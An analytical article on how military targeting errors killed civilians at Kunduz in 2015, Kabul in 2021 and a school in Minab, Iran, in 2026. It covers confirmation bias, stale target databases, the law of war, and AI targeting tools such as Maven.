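Evidence from Iraq suggests that precision reduces civilian harm when targets are chosen correctly. Nearly two-thirds of the bombs dropped in the invasion were precision-guided, and Human Rights Watch found that in most cases the bombing did minimal harm to civilians, especially when staff had planned the strikes in advance. Its director, Kenneth Roth, called the planned strikes "incredibly accurate". Careful planning, night attacks and delayed fuzes also helped limit the harm.

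Militaries may use some of the gain in accuracy to attack more places. General Michael Moseley, who commanded the air campaign, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Precision* (2003) that guided bombs had let planners strike urban targets they would otherwise have ruled out for fear of killing civilians. Someone has to describe each added target correctly.

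## Kunduz 2015 and Kabul 2021: wrong targets under live observation

More current information might have prevented the bombing of the embassy in Belgrade, and some of the raids on Iraqi leaders may have failed because the bombs arrived too late. In two later strikes in Afghanistan, American forces had live video of the target and still misidentified it. In Kunduz in October 2015, an aircrew watched a hospital for 68 minutes before opening fire on it. In Kabul in August 2021, drone crews followed an aid worker's car for eight hours before a missile destroyed it.

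### The hospital in Kunduz

The hospital belonged to Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders. It had been in the American military's no-strike database since October 2014. When the Taliban captured Kunduz at the end of September 2015, MSF gave the hospital's coordinates to American and Afghan commands. At least 35 people had received them by email before the strike, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016).

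American special forces fought their way back into the city alongside Afghan units, and by the night of 2 October they had gone almost four days with little rest. The Afghans planned to clear a compound of their own intelligence service, which they believed the Taliban held. The Americans were at the police headquarters, about 500 metres away, and could not see the compound. An AC-130, a large gunship that circles its target while firing, flew in to support them.

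The gunship took off 69 minutes early because the aircraft already supporting the troops had run out of ammunition. The gunship's crew missed the usual briefing and carried no charts of protected sites. Staff emailed the hospital's location to the gunship, but its data link failed and, according to its time stamp, the email arrived the day after the strike. Nobody checked that the crew had received the email, and nobody tried to send the location by radio.

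Over Kunduz, the crew moved the aircraft away from a ground threat to a position where its cameras were less accurate. As a result, when the ground controller radioed the correct coordinates of the intelligence compound, the camera settled on an open field 329 metres west of it. The crew searched nearby and found a large complex, in fact the hospital, about 300 metres from the field. They asked whether this was the target, and fifteen seconds later the controller said it was.

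The crew had a chance to correct the mistake when the gunship moved directly over the city. A sensor operator entered the coordinates again, and this time his camera showed the real target, which he thought looked like a county prison. He told the others he wanted to be "100% sure that this is the correct compound" before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator answered "Copy", and the pilot didn't respond. The navigator then told the controller only that the coordinates led to an open field, as the crew had seen from its earlier position.

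From then on the crew relied on a verbal description the Afghans had given through an interpreter. The target had an outer wall, several buildings inside it and an arch-shaped gate on the north side. Investigators noted that this matched a typical Afghan urban area. Only the gate helped distinguish the two sites, and the description of it fit the hospital better. The hospital had a covered vehicle entrance on the north side, while the intelligence compound's vehicle gate was on the south. The crew discussed whether the cover could count as an arch and decided it could. One of them later wrote that they had known "with 100% certainty" that they were looking at the right compound.

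The crew's reasoning about the gate was understandable, but they trusted a second-hand description over coordinates that now led to a different building. They also kept the discrepancy to themselves. The ground force had the coordinates of its objective and the crew had those of the complex it was watching, so comparing them would have revealed a gap of about 400 metres. Instead, the navigator asked the controller to confirm that the target was the large T-shaped building in the centre. The controller, who had never seen the target, confirmed it. Investigators criticised the navigator's questions as leading.

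Because the Americans had misidentified the building, they also misjudged the people in it. The crew reported nine men who did not appear to be armed. The controller immediately called them hostile on the grounds that the Taliban controlled the compound. The ground commander later said he had heard gunfire and believed that the Afghan convoy was under attack near its objective, but the convoy was nine kilometres away, where the gunship's crew could see it. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that he had no valid self-defence grounds for authorising the strike, so firing on the intended compound would also have broken the rules of engagement.

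The crew radioed the target's coordinates to its headquarters at 2.07 a.m., less than a minute before it opened fire. Nobody outside the aircraft had known them until then. Headquarters had the hospital's position on file, but it neither acknowledged the message nor plotted the coordinates.

MSF staff began telephoning at 2.19 to say that the hospital was under attack. An officer at the special forces' headquarters asked the gunship's crew whether its fire was affecting the trauma centre to the south. The crew said no, because all its fire was landing in and around the T-shaped building. The headquarters did not match the coordinates to the hospital until 2.33, and the crew fired its last round at 2.37. Headquarters staff could have done this at any time in the previous hour and a half if they had known where the gunship was aiming.

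The military investigation counted at least 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders later put the number at 42, including 14 of its staff. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* attributes the strike to human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures. Commanders considered 16 people for discipline and concluded that some had broken the law of armed conflict. They did not call this a war crime, saying the term was typically reserved for intentional acts. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan had said the strike might be a war crime.

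The most useful information that night was a database entry almost a year old, and longer observation would not necessarily have helped. At least one member of the crew had watched activity at the hospital on an earlier mission without learning that it was a medical facility. MSF had put two of its flags on the roof, but there was no red cross or red crescent. Investigators thought one of those symbols might have prevented the attack.

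### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

On 29 August 2021 the United States was completing its evacuation from Kabul airport. Three days earlier an attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 civilians there. Commanders had more than 60 intelligence reports of further attacks, and one of their most frequent details was a white Toyota Corolla. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, described the day at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

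As many as six drones were watching a compound that intelligence linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla arrived. It carried Zemerai Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation.

| Time | What the video showed | How the military read it |
|---|---|---|
| 8.52 a.m. | Two men got out at the compound and collected a bag | A link to the planned attack |
| 11.19 a.m. | Three men unloaded bags and jugs at an office | Consistent with a new report that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies |
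| After 2.00 p.m. | Men loaded the car at the same office | Explosives |
| 4.51 p.m. | The car backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and a man approached it | A threat close to the airport, and an accomplice |
| 4.53 p.m. | The missile strike produced an unexpectedly large fireball | Explosives in the car |

The office belonged to Nutrition and Education International, an aid group. Investigators later concluded that the fireball had most likely come from a propane tank behind the car. The Intercept (2021) noted that the actions used to justify the strike included picking up a laptop bag and driving a car model common on Afghan roads.

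McKenzie defended the intelligence about the first compound, from which ISIS-K fired rockets at the airport the next day. If he was right, the military correctly identified a dangerous place and then, before eight more hours of observation, wrongly assumed that a visitor was part of the threat.

The strike team carried out the attack carefully, waiting until the car had stopped and setting the fuze of a single Hellfire missile to explode inside it. The missile hit the car. The team had reported only two men in the area, but the strike killed three men and seven children. The youngest child was two years old, according to the advocacy group CIVIC. JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021) reported that the errors included failing to notice a child just before the strike.

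Military analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and concluded within three hours that at least three children had died, according to internal documents that The New York Times obtained and Common Dreams summarised. Central Command acknowledged the possibility of civilian casualties later that day. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still called the strike righteous on 1 September. The belief that the car had contained a bomb persisted until McKenzie's briefing on 17 September, more than two weeks after the strike.

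Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then interviewed 29 people, including 22 who had taken part in the strike. The public summary of his review, the Air Force's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), concludes that the participants sincerely believed the car was an imminent threat and that nobody broke the law. It attributes the strike to "execution errors" (mistakes in conducting the operation), confirmation bias and communication breakdowns.

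Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better information sharing during strikes, and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike. The Pentagon punished no one. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* called the recommendations fairly modest and objected that they covered only strikes in self-defence against imminent threats.

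McKenzie said that this "was not a rushed strike", but also that his forces had lacked time to study the target's pattern of life. He expected later strikes in Afghanistan to be more reliable because crews would have longer to watch. More time might have led someone to find out who used the office, but without that check, crews might only have seen more bags and passengers in another eight hours of watching.

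### How watching longer can make people more wrong

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support what one already believes. An observation should strengthen a suspicion only if it is more likely when the suspicion is true than when it is false. In the form known as Bayes' rule, with odds meaning the chance that the suspicion is true divided by the chance that it is false:

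new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the suspicion is true ÷ probability if it is false)

A bomber might load jugs into a car, but so might an aid worker. If both are equally likely to do it, seeing it should not change the observers' suspicion. Suppose they start with a 1% suspicion that a driver is a bomber. After watching ten such acts, they should still be at 1%. If they wrongly treat each act as twice as likely for a bomber as for an aid worker, the odds grow by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and their suspicion reaches about 91%. These numbers are illustrative, and the team in Kabul had reason to start well above 1%, but the same error can make longer surveillance increase confidence without adding knowledge.

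Each interpretation also affects the next. Once the team in Kabul took the cargo for explosives, they took a man walking up to the car for an accomplice, and a fireball seemed to confirm their belief.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Rebecca Crootof (2026) attributes both Afghan strikes to confirmation bias. That explanation fits Kabul better than Kunduz, where the sensor operator questioned the target but his doubt got lost between the navigator and the controller. At Kunduz, the bias is easiest to see in how the crew stretched the description of the gate to fit the building it was already watching.

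In both cases the images were current but the target was misidentified. The Kunduz crew needed access to the correct identification, which already existed. The Kabul team instead needed someone to look for an innocent explanation, perhaps a reviewer assigned to challenge the identification.

### How common misidentification is

Crootof quotes experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and found that misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. Her article does not explain how they selected the incidents or determined the causes. The figure counts incidents, not deaths, and may include ground shootings as well as air strikes. It is good reason to take misidentification seriously, but it doesn't mean that half of the civilians killed from the air died because of it.

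Records from Iraq and Syria give a much lower figure. The New York Times obtained 1,311 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties between 2014 and 2018. The military had judged 216 of these cases credible. The paper's reporters also visited strike sites and, in 35 of the credible cases, found the exact place and spoke to survivors or witnesses. The table gives the results from Azmat Khan's article, which appears on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The causes overlap, and a dash means the article gives no figure.

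| Cause | Pentagon records: cases | Pentagon records: casualties | Sites visited: incidents | Sites visited: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaking civilians for fighters | 4% | – | 17% | nearly a third |
| Failing to detect civilians | a fifth | slightly under a fifth | 37% | nearly three-quarters |
| Civilians entering the area after the weapon was fired | over half | 10% | – | – |
| Secondary explosions | – | nearly a third | – | half |

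The gap between 4% and 17% probably reflects how the military investigated. If a crew mistakes a farmer for a fighter, it will normally record a dead fighter, and reviewing the video won't correct the record. Across all 1,311 assessments, investigators visited a strike site only once and interviewed witnesses or survivors only twice. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, and a colleague predicted this undercount in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They also cited research in which misidentification was one of the two leading causes of civilian casualties in American operations.

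The 17% figure is also uncertain. If it means 17% of the 35 cases in which reporters found the exact place, it represents only about six incidents. Reporters also could not visit a random sample of sites in a war zone.

Extra planning time did not seem to help. At the sites the reporters visited, misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned far in advance. One such strike, in Mosul in January 2017, was supposed to hit a headquarters for foreign fighters. It killed 16 people in three civilian homes and left three Islamic State buildings down the street untouched.

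Better or newer data would have helped in other cases. Analysts sometimes spent as little as 11 seconds scanning an area for civilians. In Ramadi in 2015, a strike team saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building. Reviewers later watched the grainy footage on a large high-definition screen and concluded that the object was a child, who had died in the strike. In Tabqa, Syria, in 2017, the military bombed two supposed headquarters on the basis of single reports that were months old.

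In another case in the archive, the reverse of Kunduz, staff had a correct no-strike entry and removed it. Before striking a hospital in Mosul in February 2017, the military decided that civilians had left and that only Islamic State was using the building. A week before the attack, analysts looked at pictures of children there and concluded that bombing at night would deal with the concern. The strike killed four civilians.

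## The school in Minab, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The building had once been part of the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to press accounts of the military's inquiry, American target data still listed the building as military. The error was in the data itself, unlike at Kunduz, where headquarters had the hospital's correct position on file but the gunship's crew never received it.

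Two American officials told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "targeting error". The missiles seem to have worked. The UN Human Rights Council's independent fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission ruled out both a stray missile and damage spreading from an attack on the base.

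### Counting the dead and the missiles

The school was emptying when the missiles hit. Staff had announced that it was closing because of the war, and many bereaved parents said they had half an hour or less between the announcement and the strike. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths, collected their accounts and identified 157 of the dead by name.

Other counts run from just over 150 to at least 175. The table includes the UN mission's figure, from Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), and an early count from an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026).

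| Who gives the count | When | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission, in Global Issues | September | more than 150 | about 120 children |
| Minab's prosecutor, in Airwars | April | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus |
| Airwars | October | at least 157 | 123 children, all 13 or younger |
| Michigan Public | March | at least 165 | many of them children |
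| Iranian state media, in AP | not given | 168 | most of them children |
| The Intercept | March | at least 175 | most of them children |

The figures near 156 are the most reliable. The prosecutor announced his count after forensic work, lowering the earlier official toll of 168, and Iran had no obvious reason to understate the deaths. Airwars matched 152 of his 156 names to independent sources. The early counts were bound to be rough because doctors could not at first identify about 40 per cent of the bodies. The figure of 168 was probably the total for children and adults together, since the prosecutor treated it as the total, although CNN attributes a count of 168 children and 14 adults to Iranian state media.

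Sources disagree on the number of missiles. According to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), Bloomberg reported two Tomahawks. Airwars says at least two, and AP (2026), which reconstructed the attack from video and interviews, says at least one. Just Security and a spokesman for Iran's education ministry say three. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a hit on the school, since Just Security thinks the third missile probably landed nearby.

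### The chain of data

The table follows the information about the building from its conversion to the strike.

| Date | What happened | What the public evidence rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2017 | The building left the base and became a school | Satellite imagery |
| Up to 2026 | The target data still described it as military | Anonymous officials |
| 2019 | An analyst noted the changes in a tool with no link to the target database | Press accounts of the unpublished inquiry |
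| Before the strike | Planners used imagery about seven years old | Press accounts of the unpublished inquiry |
| Before the strike | Alerts warned that intelligence on Iranian targets needed re-vetting | Anonymous sources |
| Before the strike | Senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" | Anonymous sources |
| 28 February 2026 | Tomahawks hit the school | Video, missile fragments and anonymous officials |

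The Pentagon has published no document on the strike, so what happened inside the military is known only through leaks. Many outlets have repeated those leaks, which can make them look better supported than they are. CNN's account, for example, comes from interviews with three people, and articles that retell it add no new sources.

### A base that became a school

The building stood inside the IRGC compound until some time between 2013 and 2016. Then a fence went up around it, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened, according to New York Times reporting that Just Security summarises. A sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink.

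Other news organisations date the end of this work slightly later. Bloomberg found that the walls and separate entrances appeared complete by 2017, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) saw a play area in Google Earth imagery from the same year. In 2022, new walls separated a medical clinic from the surrounding buildings. These changes are the best-established facts in this account because anyone can compare the images. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

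The target data was therefore out of date, whereas the Belgrade file had been wrong from the start. The base next door was still a real military target, which probably made the mistake harder to notice. A video shows a Tomahawk hitting the base on the same day. A reviewer who checked whether the IRGC had a naval base on this block would have correctly found that it did, and would have caught the error only by checking where the base now ended.

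Officers at Central Command created the target coordinates using data that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied. Many officers would have been responsible for verifying that data, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. In March the investigators did not yet know how the old data had reached Central Command, or whether the DIA had newer data.

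### A note that stayed outside the database

In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. According to The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times article, the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the people who planned the strike never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. Bloomberg also reported the note in June 2026, but both accounts concern the same unpublished inquiry and may share sources.

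The database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), where target files begin. It dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its data by hand. Correcting another organisation's record requires a formal change request, and a remark in a separate tool does not count as one. Unless somebody filed a request based on the remark, the entry would have stayed the same, however many people agreed with the analyst.

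At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the MIDB, according to The Decoder. Old entries were also a known problem. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

The DIA has been developing a replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which is supposed to automate much of the work but is years behind schedule. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the DIA had no comprehensive plan for involving the system's future users. The GAO was criticising the agency's project management, not predicting a strike like the one in Minab, but its finding is relevant because those users include the people who discover that an entry is wrong and need a way to get it changed.

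Even if MARS had been finished, it might not have saved the school. Automation can compare an old entry with a newer observation only if the systems holding them exchange data, and the 2019 note was in a tool that didn't. Linking that tool to the MIDB might have helped, even without a new database.

Before the Belgrade bombing, likewise, nobody copied the Chinese embassy's new address from a 1997 report into a database. The rapid update procedures introduced after that bombing depend on somebody treating an update as urgent. In 2019, when the United States was not at war with Iran, a changed wall around one building in Minab would have looked like routine maintenance.

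### Pictures that could have shown the school

Planners used seven-year-old imagery, according to a New York Times report that The Decoder cites. Most accounts treat the imagery's age as part of the explanation, and using it clearly broke good practice. If planners used it to estimate civilian harm, and the Joint Chiefs' normal 90-day limit was still in force, its age was about 28 times the limit.

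But the age of the imagery doesn't quite explain the mistake on its own. Imagery that was seven years old in February 2026 came from about 2019, when the building had been a school for at least two years. Torpey, summarising Bloomberg, describes a commercial satellite image from 2018 that already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch, playground markings and the rows where pupils lined up for assembly. A picture taken a year later should have shown much the same.

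This discrepancy may have an innocent explanation. "Seven years" may be a rounded figure, or the military's image may have been less clear than the commercial one. Planners may also have had a picture of a school but used it only to place the aim point, because they had already taken the building's identity from the entry. If so, a newer photograph would have helped only if someone had used it to check what the building was for.

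That question would have been easier to answer in Minab than in Belgrade. The school in Minab had a playground and a football pitch inside a separate wall, while the target in Belgrade was an office block.

### The warnings about old intelligence

CNN reported on 7 July 2026 that senior commanders had received warnings that the intelligence on targets inside Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as quoted in Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*. The warnings were part of the Pentagon's software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A later CNN article, Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, adds that two of the sources said the commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush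 to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

If this is accurate, Minab differs from Belgrade in an important way. The Belgrade reviewers saw no hint of doubt in the file. At Minab, the system for catching stale data apparently worked until the last step, when people overrode it.

The evidence for this link is thin. It comes from a few unnamed people who spoke to one news organisation, and they may have had reasons to tell the story that way. The outdated record came from the intelligence side, and a story about commanders who ignored warnings shifts some of the blame elsewhere. But the claim is specific and easy to disprove, because software that issues alerts normally keeps a log of them, which the Pentagon could release.

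According to CNN's sources, the warnings were about the age of the intelligence. Nobody has reported an alert identifying the building as a school. An alert based on age can be a weak signal if most of the records are old.

Suppose planners have 1,000 targets, of which ten are wrong. The software flags all ten, along with 80 per cent of the 990 correct ones because those records are old too. It flags 802 targets, and the share of them that are wrong is

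10 / (10 + 792) ≈ 1.2%

Before the alerts, each target had a 1% chance of being wrong, so a flag barely changes that chance. A commander who looked into the first 50 flags would most likely find at most one mistake, and could easily conclude that the alerts were a nuisance.

Ignoring the flags would still be a bad decision, because all ten wrong targets are on the list whether or not the flags are informative, and the commander is about to fire at them. When an alert is weak, it makes sense to start with a quick check, such as looking at a recent picture, and save the full procedure for any target that looks odd. Full vetting by the intelligence agencies can take two days even when expedited, and nobody could have arranged that for hundreds of targets at the last minute.

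It therefore matters how much time planners had. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that this pace left less time for further confirmation. But the United States and Israel started the war, so Washington had a large say in when it began and how many targets were hit on the first day. It might have had good reasons for speed, such as surprise, but those reasons apply less to a fixed building than to a missile launcher that can move. Central Command could have left unverified buildings for the second week.

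The officials Bloomberg cited named three failures: bad intelligence, outdated imagery and too much trust in an AI targeting system. They also said that no member of the military's civilian-harm teams, which had been much reduced by then, had reviewed the site.

### An inquiry without a published report

After a strike, American analysts carry out a battle damage assessment in up to three stages. In the early stages, they check basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. The attack on the school met that standard. Cohen's sources said analysts completed the first two stages within a week and that the results pointed to American responsibility.

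Ali and Stewart (2026), in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, reported the suspected cause on 11 March, the same day as The New York Times. By then the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation and planned to interview everyone involved, from the planners to the people who fired the missiles. The investigator, a general from outside Central Command whom the Pentagon has not named, submitted findings to Central Command in April.

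On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). This is the closest the military has publicly come to accepting responsibility.

In the third stage of a damage assessment, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the satellite imagery and other intelligence about a strike. As of early July, nobody had ordered this stage for Minab. Cohen's sources called that unprecedented for such a prominent strike. They linked it to a third-stage DIA assessment from the previous year, which contradicted President Trump's claim that strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had "obliterated" them. The White House was furious, and the DIA's director later lost his job.

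A different American official told CNN that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the case needed somebody independent of every agency involved. That concern is fair, since the DIA would have been reviewing a mistake in its own data, but it doesn't explain why the two reviews couldn't run side by side, as one of the sources said they could. The official said the investigation had been delayed since April because it needed to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system.

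The secrecy may also have done practical harm. Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from the interviews, so that only a handful of officers could see it, while commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran. Those commanders were presumably using entries from the same database. In Iraq in 2003, damage assessment had been too slow for planners to learn from their failures. Here the lessons were apparently available within weeks, but most of the people who needed them could not read them.

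Members of Congress also wanted the findings. About two dozen Democratic senators wrote that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting" of what had gone wrong (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 13 July 2026).

In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. A month later, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to hold it until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026; Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). By early December, the Pentagon did not appear to have released the report.

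### The duty to verify a target

The law of war forbids attacks on civilian objects such as schools. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Article 52 defines a military target by the circumstances "ruling at the time", so past military use is not enough to make a building a target. When in doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, attackers must presume that it is civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security's legal analysis treats these rules as customary law that binds the country anyway.

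A country can break the duty to verify even if the mistake is sincere. The American military, however, considers a mistaken attack lawful if the commander reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was military. Few people dispute the good faith in the Minab case, but there is disagreement about whether it was reasonable to rely on the old entry.

Which precautions are feasible depends on the time, resources and conditions of the operation. A patrol under fire can check very little. Just Security argues that the planners at Minab were in almost the opposite position, because their target was a fixed building and its conversion was visible in unclassified satellite images. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise concluded in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

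The military's best defense is that it had to prepare more than 1,000 targets for the first day and could not examine each one as closely as critics have since examined the school. This has some merit, because critics, unlike the planners, know which building to look at. But the military also chose how many targets to include, which weakens the defense. The duty to verify targets means very little if a commander can make verification infeasible by adding more of them.

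If Central Command had time to see the result of the first strike, it had a duty to reconsider the rest. Just Security says that after the first impact the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and telephoned their parents, and that a second missile then hit the room. But Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, said the second missile came less than a minute after the first. If so, both missiles had been fired before the first one landed. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, though some of the calls to parents may have been the ones about the school's closure.

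### Whether the strike was a war crime

Breaking the law of war is not always a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilian objects "intentionally", but the United States has not joined it. Just Security argued, before most of the leaks, that an error caused by outdated entries falls well short of this standard if nobody in the chain knew the building was a school. Commanders were also unlikely to be criminally responsible for their subordinates' mistake unless somebody had specifically warned them that the building was misclassified.

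CNN's report on the bypassed warnings partly changes this account. The alerts apparently indicated that the intelligence was old, without warning about this building specifically. They could show that commanders knew they risked hitting the wrong place and went ahead, which lawyers call recklessness, but they would not prove that anyone knew about the school.

In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In passages Torpey quotes, the mission said that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure "went beyond mere negligence". The mission believed that the United States knew of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object and acted recklessly.

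In the law of war, "indiscriminate" covers attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, however accurate the weapon. A guided missile that hit its aim point can therefore be part of an indiscriminate attack if the people who fired it had not properly established what it would hit.

The mission based its finding on "reasonable grounds", a much lower standard than a criminal court would require for a conviction, and its report is not legally binding. Its members wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to Shalev, so they had to infer what American officers knew. The mission and Just Security also differ over the state of mind that a war crime requires. The mission relied on recklessness, but Just Security argues that even gross negligence would not be enough under the Rome Statute, which requires intent and knowledge.

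*The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines whether the available evidence shows any violation of the law of war, a question that comes before criminal guilt. Part I of the analysis appeared on 17 November.

American military law offers a more modest route to accountability. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes dereliction of duty an offence. Prosecutors would need to show that a particular person had a duty, such as updating or checking the entry, knew or should have known about it, and failed to carry it out. They would not have to show that anyone meant to hit a school. Even so, the case could be difficult to prove when the failures stretch over a decade and several agencies. The analyst who wrote the note in 2019 may have done more than anyone else but still not filed the right form.

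### The American position

President Trump initially blamed Iran. "They're very inaccurate, as you know, with their munitions," he told reporters in March. He assumed that a missile that hits a school must have missed its target. Iran is not known to have Tomahawks, and the American missiles appear to have been accurate. Trump later said he wasn't certain who was responsible and would accept the result of the Pentagon's investigation, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

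Hegseth told a Pentagon briefing on 10 March that Iran fired missiles "from schools and hospitals". If Iranian forces had been launching missiles from this school, it could have been a lawful target. That is a different defence from a targeting error, however, and the leaks from the inquiry all describe an error.

By July Trump was less willing to rely on the investigation, and told Fox News he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. He accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might "possibly" explain the strike, but suggested without evidence that pictures of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

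The White House and the State Department rejected the UN mission's report. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said the findings had no credibility because the Human Rights Council was biased. As quoted by AP, neither reply addresses the evidence about the target data. A senior official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians". That is consistent with the leaks, since the people who aimed at the school apparently thought it was part of a naval base.

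## Faster target selection with AI: Maven in Iran and Lavender in Gaza

Officials named an AI targeting system, the Maven Smart System, among the causes of the Minab strike. American forces used it to plan the campaign against Iran. Its main builder is Palantir, an American data company. Maven grew out of a project the Pentagon started in 2017, when drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch.

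### What Maven does and where people decide

Maven puts information from many separate systems on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in pictures, mark possible targets with a yellow box.

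*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the software also helps with later steps, including drawing up new target lists from damage reports. The table combines the two accounts.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Labels objects in images and suggests sites | Checks the labels and sites |
| Setting priorities | Ranks targets by importance | Approves or rejects each target |
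| Choosing a weapon | Compares available forces by distance, fuel and time to strike | Picks one |
| Striking | Transmits the order | Gives the order |
| Following up | Processes damage reports and lists new targets | Approves or rejects the new targets |

Maven also includes a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. For most of Maven's recent history, this has been Claude, made by Anthropic. Analysts can ask it questions in ordinary English, have it summarise documents, or use it to look for patterns in thousands of computer-vision detections.

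Accounts differ on how close Claude gets to choosing targets. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts could loosely describe the same work if Claude sorted existing database entries into a list. Other models may also have been involved. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reported that the government had acknowledged using Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, to enable strikes on Iran.

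Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". A former senior defense official told the Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that a three-star commander usually approves targets. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that, according to Pentagon officials, Maven cannot select or remove targets by itself, or correct the military's official databases. If the database lists a school as a naval building, Maven will show it as one until somebody changes the entry.

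### A thousand targets in a day

The first day's total of more than 1,000 targets was ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS. The White House said American forces had hit more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

The reported savings in labour are even larger. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had sped it up by another factor of five.

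These figures measure output but don't show whether the targets were right. An exercise can't fully test that, because its organisers know what is at each location. Much of the praise also comes from people who built or bought the system.

Software can speed up target selection without reducing scrutiny. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the collecting, the same analysts could handle ten times as many targets and still study each one about three times as long as before. No software removes all of the collecting, so the real gain would be smaller, but commanders can still choose how much of the saved time goes into checking.

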